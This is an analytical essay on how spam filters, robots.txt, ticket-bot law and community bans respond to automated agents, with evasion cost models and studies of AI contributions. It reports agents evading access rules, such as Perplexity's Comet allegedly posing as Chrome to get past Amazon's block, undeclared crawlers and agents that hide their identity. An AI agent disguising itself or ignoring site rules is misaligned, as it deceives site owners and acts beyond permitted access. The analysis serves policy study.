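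Many of the people who evaded CAPTCHAs were spammers and thieves with a financial motive, who would have ignored any rule they could easily get around. Operators like Bryan Jacobs, who let an agent edit Wikipedia because he thought it had something to add, may respond to a clear rule or an offer of limited access in ways that a spammer wouldn't. The history of CAPTCHAs doesn't show whether they would, because CAPTCHAs never offered machines a permitted way in.

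## Spam, web crawlers and ticket bots: when evading a rule pays

Email has always allowed automated messages. Shops send receipts automatically and banks send alerts, so providers could not refuse a message just because a program wrote it. They have instead tried to separate wanted senders from unwanted ones, first with filters and later with proof of identity. Website owners have mostly relied on a voluntary rule to control crawlers, the programs that collect pages for search engines and AI companies. In the US, a federal law prohibits using bots to get round ticket purchase limits.

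### Filtering email

In the late 1990s, network operators began sharing blocklists of addresses that sent spam, so that servers could refuse mail from them. Spammers moved to new addresses, often by hijacking home computers. After 2002, filters that learned which words were typical of spam became common, and spammers began to misspell those words. In January 2004 Bill Gates predicted an end to spam within two years, but in 2010 the security company Symantec classified about 89% of all email as spam.

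The share has since fallen, to 47% in 2024 according to Kaspersky, another security company. Most people see very little spam because email providers block nearly all of it. Google says that Gmail blocks more than 99.9% of spam, phishing and malware, or nearly 15 billion unwanted messages a day. If both figures are right, at most 15 million a day still arrive, or about one for every 100 users.

Spammers keep going because sending costs them almost nothing. In 2008 Kanich, Kreibich and colleagues took control of part of a network of hijacked computers and redirected its advertisements to a harmless copy of an online pharmacy. Their paper *Spamalytics* reported that about 350 million messages led to 28 attempted purchases, worth roughly 2,700 dollars. That is about eight dollars per million messages, so the business is profitable only if sending a million costs less.

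The result is a stalemate in which providers limit spam but don't eliminate it. Tightening a filter to stop the last 15 million messages would also block more legitimate mail, and users mind a missing job offer more than a stray advertisement. A spammer who gets one message in 1,000 through can send ten times as many. In *The Economics of Spam* (2012), Rao and Reiley estimated that spam cost American firms and consumers almost $20 billion a year, while spammers and the merchants they advertised took in about $200 million worldwide.

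### Checking who sent a message

Blocking a sender does little if anyone can forge the sender's address, as anyone could on the early internet. Email providers now use three standards to check it. With SPF, the owner of a domain such as example.com publishes a list of the servers that may send its mail, and the receiving server checks whether the message came from one of them. With DKIM, the sending server adds a cryptographic signature, which the receiver checks against a public key published by the domain's owner. DMARC requires the domain verified by SPF or DKIM to match the one in the address the reader sees. It also lets the domain's owner tell receivers whether to deliver, quarantine or reject a message that fails.

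A message can pass all three checks and still be spam, because a spammer can register a domain and set up the standards correctly. The checks help because they let an email provider track each domain's reputation. Once the provider knows that a message really came from example.com, it can count how many users complain about that domain and treat its next message accordingly. Web Bot Auth does the same job for agents that visit websites.

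In February 2024 Google and Yahoo began to require all three authentication standards from bulk senders, which Google defines as those sending 5,000 or more messages a day to Gmail addresses. These senders must also offer an easy way to unsubscribe and keep spam complaints below 0.3%. Google later reported that Gmail users received 65% fewer unauthenticated messages. That figure reflects adoption of the standards and doesn't show that spam fell by as much. It is still a large change for a rule that no law required, and companies complied because Google could block their email to customers.

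This system puts small senders at a disadvantage, because a new mail server has no reputation and large providers tend to distrust servers they don't know. Carlos Fenollosa, who had run his own mail server for 23 years, gave up in 2022 because big providers kept rejecting his messages or putting them in spam folders, even though he followed the standards. Most people in his position now pay a large provider to send their mail.

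### Robots.txt

A website's robots.txt file lists which crawlers may fetch which pages. Website owners have used such files since 1994, but a crawler obeys them only if its operator programs it to. After ChatGPT's release, many owners turned to robots.txt to restrict AI crawlers. According to *terms.txt* (2026), almost none of the text in several common AI training datasets came from sites that restricted AI crawlers in April 2023. A year later, such restrictions covered more than a quarter of the text from the most actively maintained sites.

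In *Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives* (2025), Kim, Bock and colleagues tested whether crawlers obey a website's robots.txt file. They changed the file on one busy university website every two weeks, making it stricter each time. The first version let all crawlers fetch almost everything. The second set a 30-second wait between pages, the third restricted most crawlers to a single section, and the last barred most of them completely. The table shows how far several kinds of crawler complied.

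| Kind of crawler | Wait 30 seconds | Stay in one section | Stay out |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI assistants | 91.0% | 13.1% | 100% |
| Collectors of AI training data | 56.0% | 35.2% | 77.1% |
| AI search crawlers | 89.5% | 67.3% | 34.8% |
| Browsers run by a program | 3.6% | 27.8% | 1.1% |
| Average of all nine kinds | 61.8% | 31.4% | 26.1% |

On average, crawlers complied less with stricter rules, as Kim and colleagues conclude, but AI assistants and collectors of training data complied most with the strictest rule. OpenAI's GPTBot and Anthropic's ClaudeBot both scored 100% on it. Apple's Applebot scored 4.3% although Apple had promised to obey, and ByteDance's Bytespider scored 2.8% without such a promise. The scores for AI assistants as a group match those of a single crawler, OpenAI's ChatGPT-User, so they are weak evidence about assistants in general.

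The scores probably understate compliance. Kim and colleagues left out any crawler that visited fewer than five times under one of the versions of robots.txt, which would exclude some that obeyed by staying away. Other programs may also have broken the rules under a well-behaved crawler's name. But 15 of 47 crawlers never opened the file during the strictest test. Small studies had been more encouraging, and *Is Misinformation More Open* (2025) cites one in which the major AI crawlers generally respected robots.txt.

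Later figures come mainly from TollBit, a company that helps publishers charge AI companies for access and so gains when publishers worry about crawlers. In TollBit's *State of the AI Bots*, 13.26% of AI bots' requests ignored robots.txt in the second quarter of 2025, four times the earlier rate. By the fourth quarter the share was 30%, according to Digiday. PPC Land's *15% of AI page fetchers in Europe reached disallowed URLs, TollBit finds* (2026) covers the first half of 2026 and uses a different measure, the share of AI page fetchers that reached forbidden pages on European sites. These bots load a page when somebody has just asked a chatbot a question. One of them, ChatGPT-User, reached forbidden pages on nearly half of the European sites that had named it in their robots.txt files.

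TollBit counts every such request as a breach, but some operators deny that the rule applies. In December 2025 OpenAI removed its commitment to robots.txt for ChatGPT-User, on the grounds that a person has asked for the page. Google and Perplexity take much the same position on their own fetchers, while Anthropic says that all of its crawlers obey the file. A crawler that ignores robots.txt under its own name breaks the site's rule openly, so the owner can still block it by name. Crawlers that change their names are harder to stop. In August 2025 Cloudflare reported that Perplexity had used undeclared names and changing networks to fetch pages from sites that had barred its declared crawler. In 2025, 41% of malicious bot traffic claimed to come from Google's Chrome browser, according to eWeek's *Bots Now Outnumber Humans Online as Chrome Becomes Their Top Disguise*.

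Even crawlers that only read can be expensive. Petrillo and Müller explain in *Bot Traffic at Wikimedia* that people mostly read popular articles, which the Wikimedia Foundation caches on servers near them, while crawlers fetch obscure pages that have to come from the main data centres. Bots account for 35% of page views but 65% of the most expensive traffic. Some ignore robots.txt and evade rate limits. The foundation is therefore moving towards tiers of access with enforced limits rather than closing the site, which would defeat the purpose of an encyclopedia meant for everybody.

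### Blocking by default

Cloudflare can enforce a site owner's choice because requests to its customers' sites pass through its network first. Since July 2024 its customers have been able to block AI crawlers with one click, and in July 2025 it began blocking them by default on new customers' sites. In July 2026 it replaced the single switch with separate controls for search, training and agents (The Decoder, *Cloudflare replaces its blanket AI bot block with granular controls*). The agent category covers both page fetchers such as ChatGPT-User and AI models that operate a browser for someone.

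Since 15 September, Cloudflare has blocked training crawlers and agents by default on new customers' pages that carry advertisements, while still allowing search crawlers. It reasons that an advertisement shows the owner wanted a person to see the page. Operators that declare their crawlers and then misuse the content can lose their verified status across Cloudflare's network. Cloudflare, quoted by PPC Land, calls this "a deterrent with teeth". It deters companies that want to keep crawling under their own names, but an operator that never declared its crawler has no verified status to lose.

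### Amazon and Perplexity

Perplexity, an AI search company, makes a browser called Comet, whose assistant can shop for its user. Before the release, Amazon told Perplexity that its AI products could not use the Amazon store. Perplexity declined to have the assistant identify itself by name, which would have let Amazon block it, according to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026). Amazon put up a technical barrier on 19 August 2025 and alleges that Perplexity released an update within 24 hours to evade it (PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace*). In November Amazon sued, accusing Perplexity of disguising Comet as Chrome. Perplexity argued that an agent acting for a customer has the same permissions as the customer.

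In March 2026 a district court ordered Perplexity to keep its Comet assistant out of Amazon's customer accounts. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western US, paused the order within days and set it aside on 4 August. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) explains the reasoning. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking, punishes anyone who "accesses" a computer without authorisation. Comet's assistant takes screenshots on the user's computer and sends them to Perplexity. Perplexity's servers send back instructions, and the user's computer then communicates with Amazon. The judges held that the customer, not Perplexity, had accessed Amazon's computers, so Amazon was unlikely to win under that law.

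The judges also found Amazon's evidence of harm weak, and wrote that an order against Perplexity "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology". They limited the decision to the hacking law and a similar Californian one. The result might differ for a more autonomous agent, or for one that contacted Amazon from its maker's servers, and Amazon could still sue for breach of contract.

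Amazon asked for a rehearing, arguing that website owners are best placed to guard against agents' unintended actions. On 10 September the court refused, leaving the August ruling in place (MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026)). Eleven days later Amazon filed an amended complaint in the lower court that relies more on contract law, and accused Perplexity of misleading the appeals court. Constantin (2026) reports in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* that Amazon had also just blocked Meta's assistant, Muse. Amazon complains that Muse doesn't identify itself and appears to store customers' login details. Meta says Muse cannot see passwords.

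Amazon wants agents to "operate openly" and to accept its decision about whether to let them in. A company that identified its agent on those terms would gain nothing and would make the agent easier to refuse. The ruling also removed, for now, the most serious penalty for keeping an agent disguised.

### Ticket bots

The Better Online Ticket Sales Act, or BOTS Act, became US law in December 2016. It forbids getting around the technical measures that a ticket seller uses to enforce purchase limits, and selling tickets obtained that way, but it doesn't ban bots as such. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and state attorneys general can bring cases.

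The FTC has rarely enforced the law against ticket bots. It brought its first cases in January 2021, against three ticket-reselling businesses that it accused of buying more than 150,000 tickets. Robertson reported in *FTC fines three ticket scalping companies for illegally using bots* that they agreed to pay a total of 3.7 million dollars, which is less than 25 dollars a ticket. The FTC's next action, against Key Investment Group in August 2025, was only the second in nearly a decade, according to the National Consumers League. The FTC alleges that the company used thousands of Ticketmaster accounts to buy about 380,000 tickets in 14 months for nearly 57 million dollars, and resold some of them for about 64 million.

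Enforcement has since picked up. Elite Events, a ticket broker in Georgia, agreed to pay $300,000, and in March 2026 an FTC official named the Act among the agency's priorities (National Law Review, *FTC Signals Enforcement Priorities for Consumer Protection in 2026*, 2026). Nobody has published a good estimate of how many bot purchases the Act has prevented, but the signs are not encouraging. Ticketmaster blamed bots for much of the trouble in its sale of Taylor Swift tickets in November 2022, almost six years after the Act passed.

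### A condition for evasion

An operator choosing between evading a rule and taking the honest route can compare what each is worth. Let *V* be the gain from getting through, *C* the cost of trying, *d* the chance of detection, *L* the penalty if caught, and *W* the value of the honest route. Evasion pays when

(1 − *d*)*V* − *C* − *dL* > *W*

Put another way, evasion pays as long as *d* is below (*V* − *C* − *W*) / (*V* + *L*).

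Suppose an operator earns 100 dollars for each fix that its agent gets into a project like Dana's calendar library. Disguising the agent costs 10 dollars per attempt, and being caught costs 50 dollars in lost accounts and reputation. If Dana bans agents, an honest operator stays away, so *W* is zero. If she catches half of the disguised agents, evasion earns 50 − 10 − 25 = 15 dollars on average, and the operator will try it. If she instead lets declared agents submit one fix a week, and this is worth 20 dollars to the operator, declaring the agent earns more than disguising it.

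The table shows how often Dana would have to catch disguised agents to make evasion unprofitable.

| What Dana allows declared agents to do | Value to the operator (*W*) | Detection rate needed |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 dollars | 60% |
| Report bugs | 2 dollars | 59% |
| Submit one fix a week | 20 dollars | 47% |
| Submit several fixes a week | 60 dollars | 20% |

Allowing one fix a week changes this operator's behaviour only if Dana catches between 47% and 60% of disguised agents. If she catches fewer, the operator evades either way, and if she catches more, it would obey even a ban. The width of that range is *W* / (*V* + *L*), so an offer worth little makes almost no difference. Permission to report bugs, for example, lowers the required detection rate by about one percentage point. Wikipedia's bot flag is likewise worth little to an agent that writes one article a day.

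The gain also nearly disappears when the operator wants something that no grade allows. A reseller might want 200 tickets for a concert with a limit of four, and expect to make 50 dollars on each. The whole batch would bring in 10,000 dollars, while buying within the limit would bring in 200. If accounts and proxies cost 500 dollars and the penalty is 25 dollars a ticket, or 5,000 in total, evasion pays unless the chance of detection is at least 62%. If the seller allowed no purchases at all, the threshold would be 63%. At a more realistic 10% chance of detection, the reseller makes 8,000 dollars on average by cheating. Raising the limit from four tickets to six would hardly change that, but a much higher chance of detection would.

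The condition assumes that an operator must choose one route, but an operator could declare one agent and secretly run another, keeping the 20 dollars as long as nobody connects the two. If Dana can connect them and withdraws the declared agent's access whenever she catches the hidden one, evasion stops paying once she catches about 53% of hidden agents. That is less than the 60% she must catch under a ban, but more than the 47% she must catch when operators have to choose one route. If she can't connect them, allowing declared agents does nothing to discourage hidden ones.

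Graded access also makes a detector's flags less reliable, because AI posts become rarer among the remaining accounts once honest operators declare their agents. On the imagined question-and-answer site, 62% of the flags were wrong. If half of the AI answers came from newly declared agents and no longer needed checking, that share would rise to 77%.

### From bots to agents

Judging by these cases, operators will probably disguise agents whenever declaring them leads only to a refusal. Large companies seem more willing to identify themselves when someone controls access to something they need, as Google did with bulk mailers. The record of robots.txt shows that an equally firm rule does much less when no one controls access. A severe law also does little if ticket resellers expect to escape it. Institutions that accept mail or visitors from strangers can therefore expect evasion to continue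 at a tolerable level, as spam has.

Agents differ from older bots partly because their work is getting cheaper, which matters most when each success earns little. Suppose an operator gains one dollar from an accepted patch and faces no penalty if a maintainer rejects it. If each patch costs 40 cents to produce, submitting them is worthwhile only if at least 40% are accepted. At four cents, 4% is enough. But for the operator who earns 100 dollars a fix, cutting the cost of an attempt from ten dollars to one would raise the detection rate needed to deter them only from 60% to 66%. Cheaper agents will therefore probably lead to many more low-value attempts, much like spam.

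The other difference is that an agent may break a rule without its operator choosing to, as OpenAI's agents apparently did on the German programming wiki. The condition for evasion doesn't apply then, but the prospect of a penalty can still give operators a reason to supervise their agents better.

If a company runs 1,000 agents, each with a 1% chance of trespassing on somebody's site, about ten will trespass. If site owners trace one trespass in five and each traced trespass costs the company $5,000, the company should expect to pay $10,000, so it has a financial reason to spend up to that much on prevention. If owners could trace every trespass, the figure would be $50,000. Better tracing therefore gives this company more reason to prevent trespass, as a more generous offer of access would give a deliberate evader more reason to comply.

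## What each response costs honest people and useful agents

Better tracing and stricter rules also affect people who never meant to break a rule, and agents whose work an institution would have wanted. These harms are hard to count because people often leave when a moderator wrongly removes their work. The best measurements come from Stack Exchange, a network of nearly 180 question-and-answer sites. Some of its sites banned AI-written content within months of ChatGPT's release and others did not, so researchers could compare them.

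### What happened when Stack Exchange sites banned AI text

Ma, He and colleagues (2026), in *The Double-edged Effect of Banning Generative AI on Online Question-and-Answer Communities*, studied the 18 sites that had announced a ban by April 2023. Moderators there used detectors and their own judgement to find and remove suspected AI answers, and could suspend the people who posted them.

The researchers matched the banning sites with others of similar age, activity and subject, because ChatGPT was changing how people asked questions everywhere and a simple before-and-after comparison would have been misleading. This left 15 sites with a ban and 85 without, and the researchers compared how the two groups changed from week to week. If questions had fallen by 10% on sites without a ban and by 4% on sites with one, the estimated effect of the ban would be a gain of about six percentage points.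 This method works only if the two groups would have followed the same trend without the bans, as they had in the weeks just before.

After a ban, a site received about 13% more questions than expected from its matches, while the number of answers per question did not change. The share of questions that got an accepted answer within eight hours fell by 3.3 percentage points from roughly 16.7%, a drop of about a fifth. For every 100 questions a site would have had without a ban, about 17 of them solved within eight hours, it had 113 questions with a ban and about 15 solved in that time.

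On sites outside science and technology, such as those on culture and the arts, questions rose by roughly a quarter and the share with a prompt solution fell by 6.7 points. Science and technology sites showed no significant change. When the researchers used a newer method that better handles bans starting on different dates, the effects for all sites together were no longer statistically significant, but those outside science and technology remained. The 13% figure is therefore less certain than the finding for non-technical sites, which itself rests on only some of the 15 banning sites.

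Ma and colleagues explain the pattern by the quality of the answers people could get from ChatGPT instead. Two annotators rated ChatGPT's answers to 1,612 older questions from across the network. The rise in questions came mainly from sites where those answers were poor and a promise of human answers mattered more. Quick solutions fell on the sites where ChatGPT did well, presumably because contributors there had been using it to answer. Outside science and technology, questions also became longer and more subjective after a ban, so they took more work to answer.

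That last change may matter more than the loss of AI answers. The researchers' detector classed only 3.6% of about 230,000 answers as AI-written, and the sites averaged roughly one answer per question. Removing those answers could explain the whole drop in questions solved within eight hours only if askers had been accepting nearly all of them that quickly. The detector may have missed many AI answers, but it seems more likely that people were asking harder questions.

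### Studies that found declines

Wang and Zheng (2024), in *Can Banning AI-generated Content Save User-Generated Q&A Platforms?*, studied bans on the same network and reached a more negative conclusion. They compared each site that had a ban with a weighted mix of sites that didn't, and found that bans reduced the number and quality of both questions and answers, as well as the number of resolved questions. In their account, human answers that were worse on average partly replaced the banned ones, and the disappointing answers led people to ask fewer questions.

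In *Unraveling the Impact*, Borwankar, Khern-am-nuai and Kannan compared Stack Overflow with a programming forum on Reddit. After the ban, Stack Overflow's users wrote longer answers that received more upvotes, but they posted fewer questions and answers, and fewer people contributed for the first time.

The studies that measured whether questions were solved agree that bans left fewer solved, or fewer solved promptly. The studies disagree about whether people asked more questions under a ban. Ma and colleagues describe Wang and Zheng's data as dominated by Stack Overflow, where ChatGPT was drawing programmers away with or without a ban. If the comparison sites lost fewer people to ChatGPT, the analysis would wrongly attribute some of Stack Overflow's loss to the ban. This could explain the disagreement, but nobody has settled it.

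All three studies concern text from early models that people copied and pasted under their own names. They provide little evidence about a ban on autonomous agents, which can post hundreds of answers without anyone reading them, or about current models, which answer technical questions far better than ChatGPT did in 2023. Stack Overflow's *Policy* (2022) began as a temporary measure by the moderators who happened to be on the site that weekend, and it was still in force in July 2026. Among other sites in the network, Mathematics bans AI content, while Physics and History allow it with a proper reference, according to *UQ* (2025). Ma and colleagues suggest deciding question by question, with moderators marking some as open to AI answers and reserving others for people.

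### How often projects accept agents' work

Agents' usefulness is easier to measure on GitHub, where a public record shows whether anyone merged a pull request. *The Rise of AI Teammates in Software Engineering (SE) 3.0* (Li, Zhang and Hassan, 2025) assembled AIDev, a collection of agents' pull requests that most later studies use. *On the Use of Agentic Coding* (Watanabe and colleagues, 2025) studied Claude Code. *Merged, Not Measured* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) looked at five projects that received many pull requests from both people and agents. *Do AI Coding Agents Write Infrastructure as Code Like Humans?* (Barrak, Ksontini and Wehbe, 2026) examined about 349,000 changes to the files that set up servers and networks, searching for agents that worked under a developer's account and left traces only in the commits.

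| Study | Pull requests from | Agents' work merged | People's work merged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Popular projects, 2025 | 38.2% (Copilot) to 65.3% (Codex) | 76.8% |
| Watanabe and colleagues | Projects using Claude Code | 83.8% | 91.0% |
| Qi and colleagues | Five projects, January to June 2025 | 41% | 80% |
| Barrak and colleagues, undisclosed agents | January 2025 to May 2026 | 87.4% | 78.9% |

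Projects with at least 500 stars merged 61% of the 11,048 closed agent pull requests counted in *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026). So projects accept a large share of agents' work, though usually a smaller share than they accept from people. Barrak's last row looks like an exception because undisclosed agents mostly work in repositories that merge nearly everything. Within the same repository, maintainers merged these agents' work 4.0 percentage points less often than people's.

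In most of the cases behind the 60% merge rate, the agent worked for somebody who already belonged to the project, so Dana can't assume that a stranger's agent has a 60% chance of being useful. *Let's Make Every Pull Request Meaningful* (2026) found that the account that submitted an agent's pull request also merged it in 77.5% of cases, compared with 57.6% for people's pull requests. Russo (2026), in *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters*, reports that developers or their software merged more than half of the accepted agent pull requests within six minutes. GitHub's public labels don't solve the problem, because *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (2026) shows that even people labelled as outsiders mostly merge their own work.

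In the projects that *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) covers, the share of agents' work merged without review fell from over 50% to about 12% by February 2026, slightly below the share for people's work. Later merges are therefore better evidence of quality than early ones.

Qi and colleagues followed pull requests through review to find the stage at which agents' work fell behind people's. A person other than the author approved 35% of the agents' pull requests and 53% of the people's. Projects merged 95% of the agents' approved pull requests and 96% of the people's. Much of the overall gap in merge rates came from people merging their own unapproved changes, which agents could rarely do. When the researchers counted only merges by someone other than the author, the agents' rate was slightly higher, at 39% against 35% for people.

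One of their cases suggests that the sender's identity sometimes matters more than the code. Devin, a commercial coding agent, proposed deleting two lines from crewAI, a framework for building agents, because they duplicated text in the model's prompt. The only response was an AI-written review posted from a maintainer's account, and Devin closed the request for inactivity after eight days. Four weeks later, a developer proposed deleting the same two lines. Another contributor approved the change within seven minutes, and it was merged seven minutes after that.

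Approved work isn't always good, though. Qi and colleagues re-ran 30 merged fixes that agents had written to make programs faster. Eighteen worked, three fell short of the promised gain, and nine made no significant difference or made things slower. Fourteen of the 30 also changed how the program behaved in ways the description didn't mention. The researchers chose fixes that were easy to run, so these shares may not be typical, and they didn't run the same test on fixes written by people. Barrak and colleagues compared how often agents and people introduced wasteful settings in cloud configurations, and found that agents did so in 10.4% of their changes and people in 10.3%.

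### Flaws that AI has found

A security flaw is just as real whoever finds it, so refusing AI-assisted reports is especially harmful. Stenberg estimated in *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (2026) that AI tools had led to between 200 and 300 bug fixes in curl over eight to ten months. They had also found probably a dozen or more of the security flaws that curl had published in the public CVE catalogue. He later estimated in *High-Quality Chaos* that curl might publish close to 50 in 2026, a record. Maintainers of projects including the Linux kernel, Firefox, git and Django told him that they were seeing the same trend.

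Some of these finders are much closer to autonomous agents than to a person using a chatbot. *AISLE Discovered Six curl CVEs After OpenAI and Anthropic Found Zero* (Fort, 2026) describes an autonomous system that found six vulnerabilities in curl within days of two leading AI companies' tools reporting no further vulnerabilities. Fort's company sells the system, but the six flaws have CVE numbers.

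In October, a curl maintainer signed the project up for OSS-Scanner, Anthropic's service for searching important open-source code. According to *curl on OSS-Scanner* (Stenberg, 2026), the scanner's first email, on 5 November, listed 45 vulnerabilities and 23 ordinary bugs. Most came with a way to reproduce the problem, and many with a suggested fix. The curl team judged that five of the 45 were vulnerabilities, 36 were only bugs, and three were not bugs. Following the advice in the remaining report would have created the flaw it warned about. The scanner overstated the severity of its findings, but 41 of the 45 pointed to something worth fixing.

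This is a simple form of graded access. The operator is known, and the maintainers invited it and could withdraw. A ban on AI reports would have deprived curl's users of those fixes and left the flaws open to attackers with similar tools. It would also have caused trouble for the maintainers who sell support for curl, whose contracts, Stenberg says, oblige them to provide secure releases.

Good reports still take up reviewers' time. Stenberg (2026), in *High volume AI vulnerability reports*, says each one takes hours to days to assess and better reports take longer, although the fix itself is usually quick.

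### Who pays for mistakes

On 24 October 2026, a moderator of r/opensource, Reddit's general forum for open-source software, banned projects that use AI, were made with it or are meant to work with it. According to Zorz, the post also set conditions for projects without any AI. A project had to be at least a year old and actively maintained, with an approved licence, an existing community and about three or more contributors. The person posting needed a Reddit account at least a year old with significant activity. Registered nonprofits could avoid the minimums by asking first, but an individual who tried to post and then asked for an exception would get a permanent ban.

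One user had maintained a package without AI for nine years, and it had more than 300 GitHub stars, but it no longer qualified because the user was its only contributor. The moderator admitted there was no "objective" way to enforce the separate AI clause, whereas anyone can count contributors. As a result, the conditions that were easiest to apply excluded solo developers who had done nothing wrong.

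New teams had a different problem, because a project needs users and contributors to become established and would look for them on a forum like this one, as Popular AI (2026) points out in *Reddit's open-source AI ban is punishing the independent developers*. By contrast, GitHub's cap on open pull requests lets a newcomer submit something straight away and earn an exemption.

People who write in a second language lost out most clearly. The post told those who don't speak English to "find a different community", because the moderators could not tell AI-written posts from AI-translated ones. Wikipedia lets editors who know both languages use AI to help translate. A forum could ask people to post the original text beside the translation, so that moderators could at least check the translation. Rules that require contributors to write their own explanations, such as the EFF's, may also be harder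 on second-language writers, though nobody seems to have measured this.

The moderators had a reason to act. They estimated that they received 20 requests for exceptions a day, and Dan Brown, another moderator, said that the person who wrote the rules had done most of the difficult moderation work. But Brown objected to the language rule and said he could find no sign that the moderators had discussed the changes beforehand. On 26 October he announced that he was leaving the team. The same day, the rules' author promised adjustments and confirmed that Linux was still welcome, even though Torvalds uses AI in his kernel work. Incidental features such as automatic captions might be allowed too. By the next day, the moderators had given smaller projects no test they could use to tell whether they qualified for an exception.

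Newcomers to open source may be losing opportunities too. *A Longitudinal Analysis of Good First Issue Practices and Newcomer Pull Requests* (2026) studied 30 popular projects that set aside easy tasks for beginners. Projects merged 61.9% of newcomers' pull requests for these tasks in the second year of the study, but only 42.2% in the fourth. The tasks also became rarer after January 2024, falling from 0.91% to 0.63% of issues. The study doesn't show that AI caused either change. But a maintainer who expects agents to take the easy tasks has less reason to write them up, and a beginner can't easily show that a first patch is their own work.

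Disclosing an agent's involvement can also hurt a contribution's chances. Barrak and colleagues found that maintainers were 8.4 percentage points less likely to merge work from agents that identified themselves than the same kind of work by people in the same repository. For most kinds of change, undisclosed agents did about as well as people. Some of this difference may be justified, since a developer who submits an agent's work under their own account may have checked it more carefully. It still fits Babka's complaint that maintainers treat people who disclose AI use worse than people who lie.

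### The four responses compared

Reducing these burdens can take more of reviewers' time. Suppose a project receives 100 submissions a week, 40 from people and 60 from autonomous agents. Half of the people's submissions and a third of the agents' are useful, so each group supplies 20 useful ones. Each review takes half an hour. With no rule, the maintainers would spend 50 hours a week on reviews and find all 40 useful submissions.

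Suppose also that 12 of the agents' 60 submissions (20%) come from operators who evade the rules by passing their agents' work off as human, and the other 48 come from operators who obey. The maintainers review the 12 disguised submissions like any others, unless a limit on every sender holds them back.

Operators who obey a ban send nothing. If a named person must answer for the work, these operators have time to read only half of what their agents produce, and they send the eight useful submissions they find. Under graded access, the project admits a third of the declared agents' submissions (16), choosing agents with good records. Of these, 12 are useful, and the scheme takes three hours a week to run. A limit on every sender lets through 15 of the agents' submissions, disguised or not, and 36 of the 40 human submissions, because it also holds back a few prolific people.

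All these figures are invented. The table gives the results, and then the results if 80% of the agents' submissions come from evaders.

| Response | Hours (20% evade) | Useful work kept | Useful per 10 hours | Hours (80% evade) | Useful work kept | Useful per 10 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 50 | 40 | 8.0 | 50 | 40 | 8.0 |
| Ban on agents | 26 | 24 | 9.2 | 44 | 36 | 8.2 |
| A named person answers | 30 | 32 | 10.7 | 45 | 38 | 8.4 |
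| Graded access | 37 | 36 | 9.7 | 49 | 39 | 8.0 |
| Limit on every sender | 25.5 | 23 | 9.0 | 25.5 | 23 | 9.0 |

A project with 50 hours to spare would do best with no rule, since every rule loses some useful work. For a project short of reviewers, the useful work found per hour matters more, and the best response by that measure depends on the evasion rate. When 20% evade, the named-person rule is the best of the four responses and the limit on every sender is the worst, but the limit is the best when 80% evade. The limit overtakes the ban once about 28% of agents' submissions come from evaders, graded access at about 40%, and the named-person rule at about 59%.

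The limit performs best when evasion is common because an agent can't get past it by pretending to be a person. Its operator would need extra accounts. If evaders could open as many accounts as they liked, the limit would yield only 8.0 useful contributions per ten hours, no better than having no rule.

The table also assumes that the same share of operators evade under every response, but some would declare their agents if the project offered them enough in return. If graded access reduced evasion from 80% to 70%, it would match the ban's 8.2. If half of agents' submissions were useful, as half of people's are, the project would find no more useful work per hour under a ban than with no rule, and would end up with less of it.

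Wrongful accusations hardly affect how many useful contributions maintainers find per hour of review. If maintainers enforcing the ban mistook one human submission in ten for an agent's and closed it unread, they would lose two useful contributions a week but save two hours. They would still find 9.2 useful contributions per ten hours, so they would have little reason to notice the mistake. Over a year, they would wrongly close about 200 submissions that people had written themselves.
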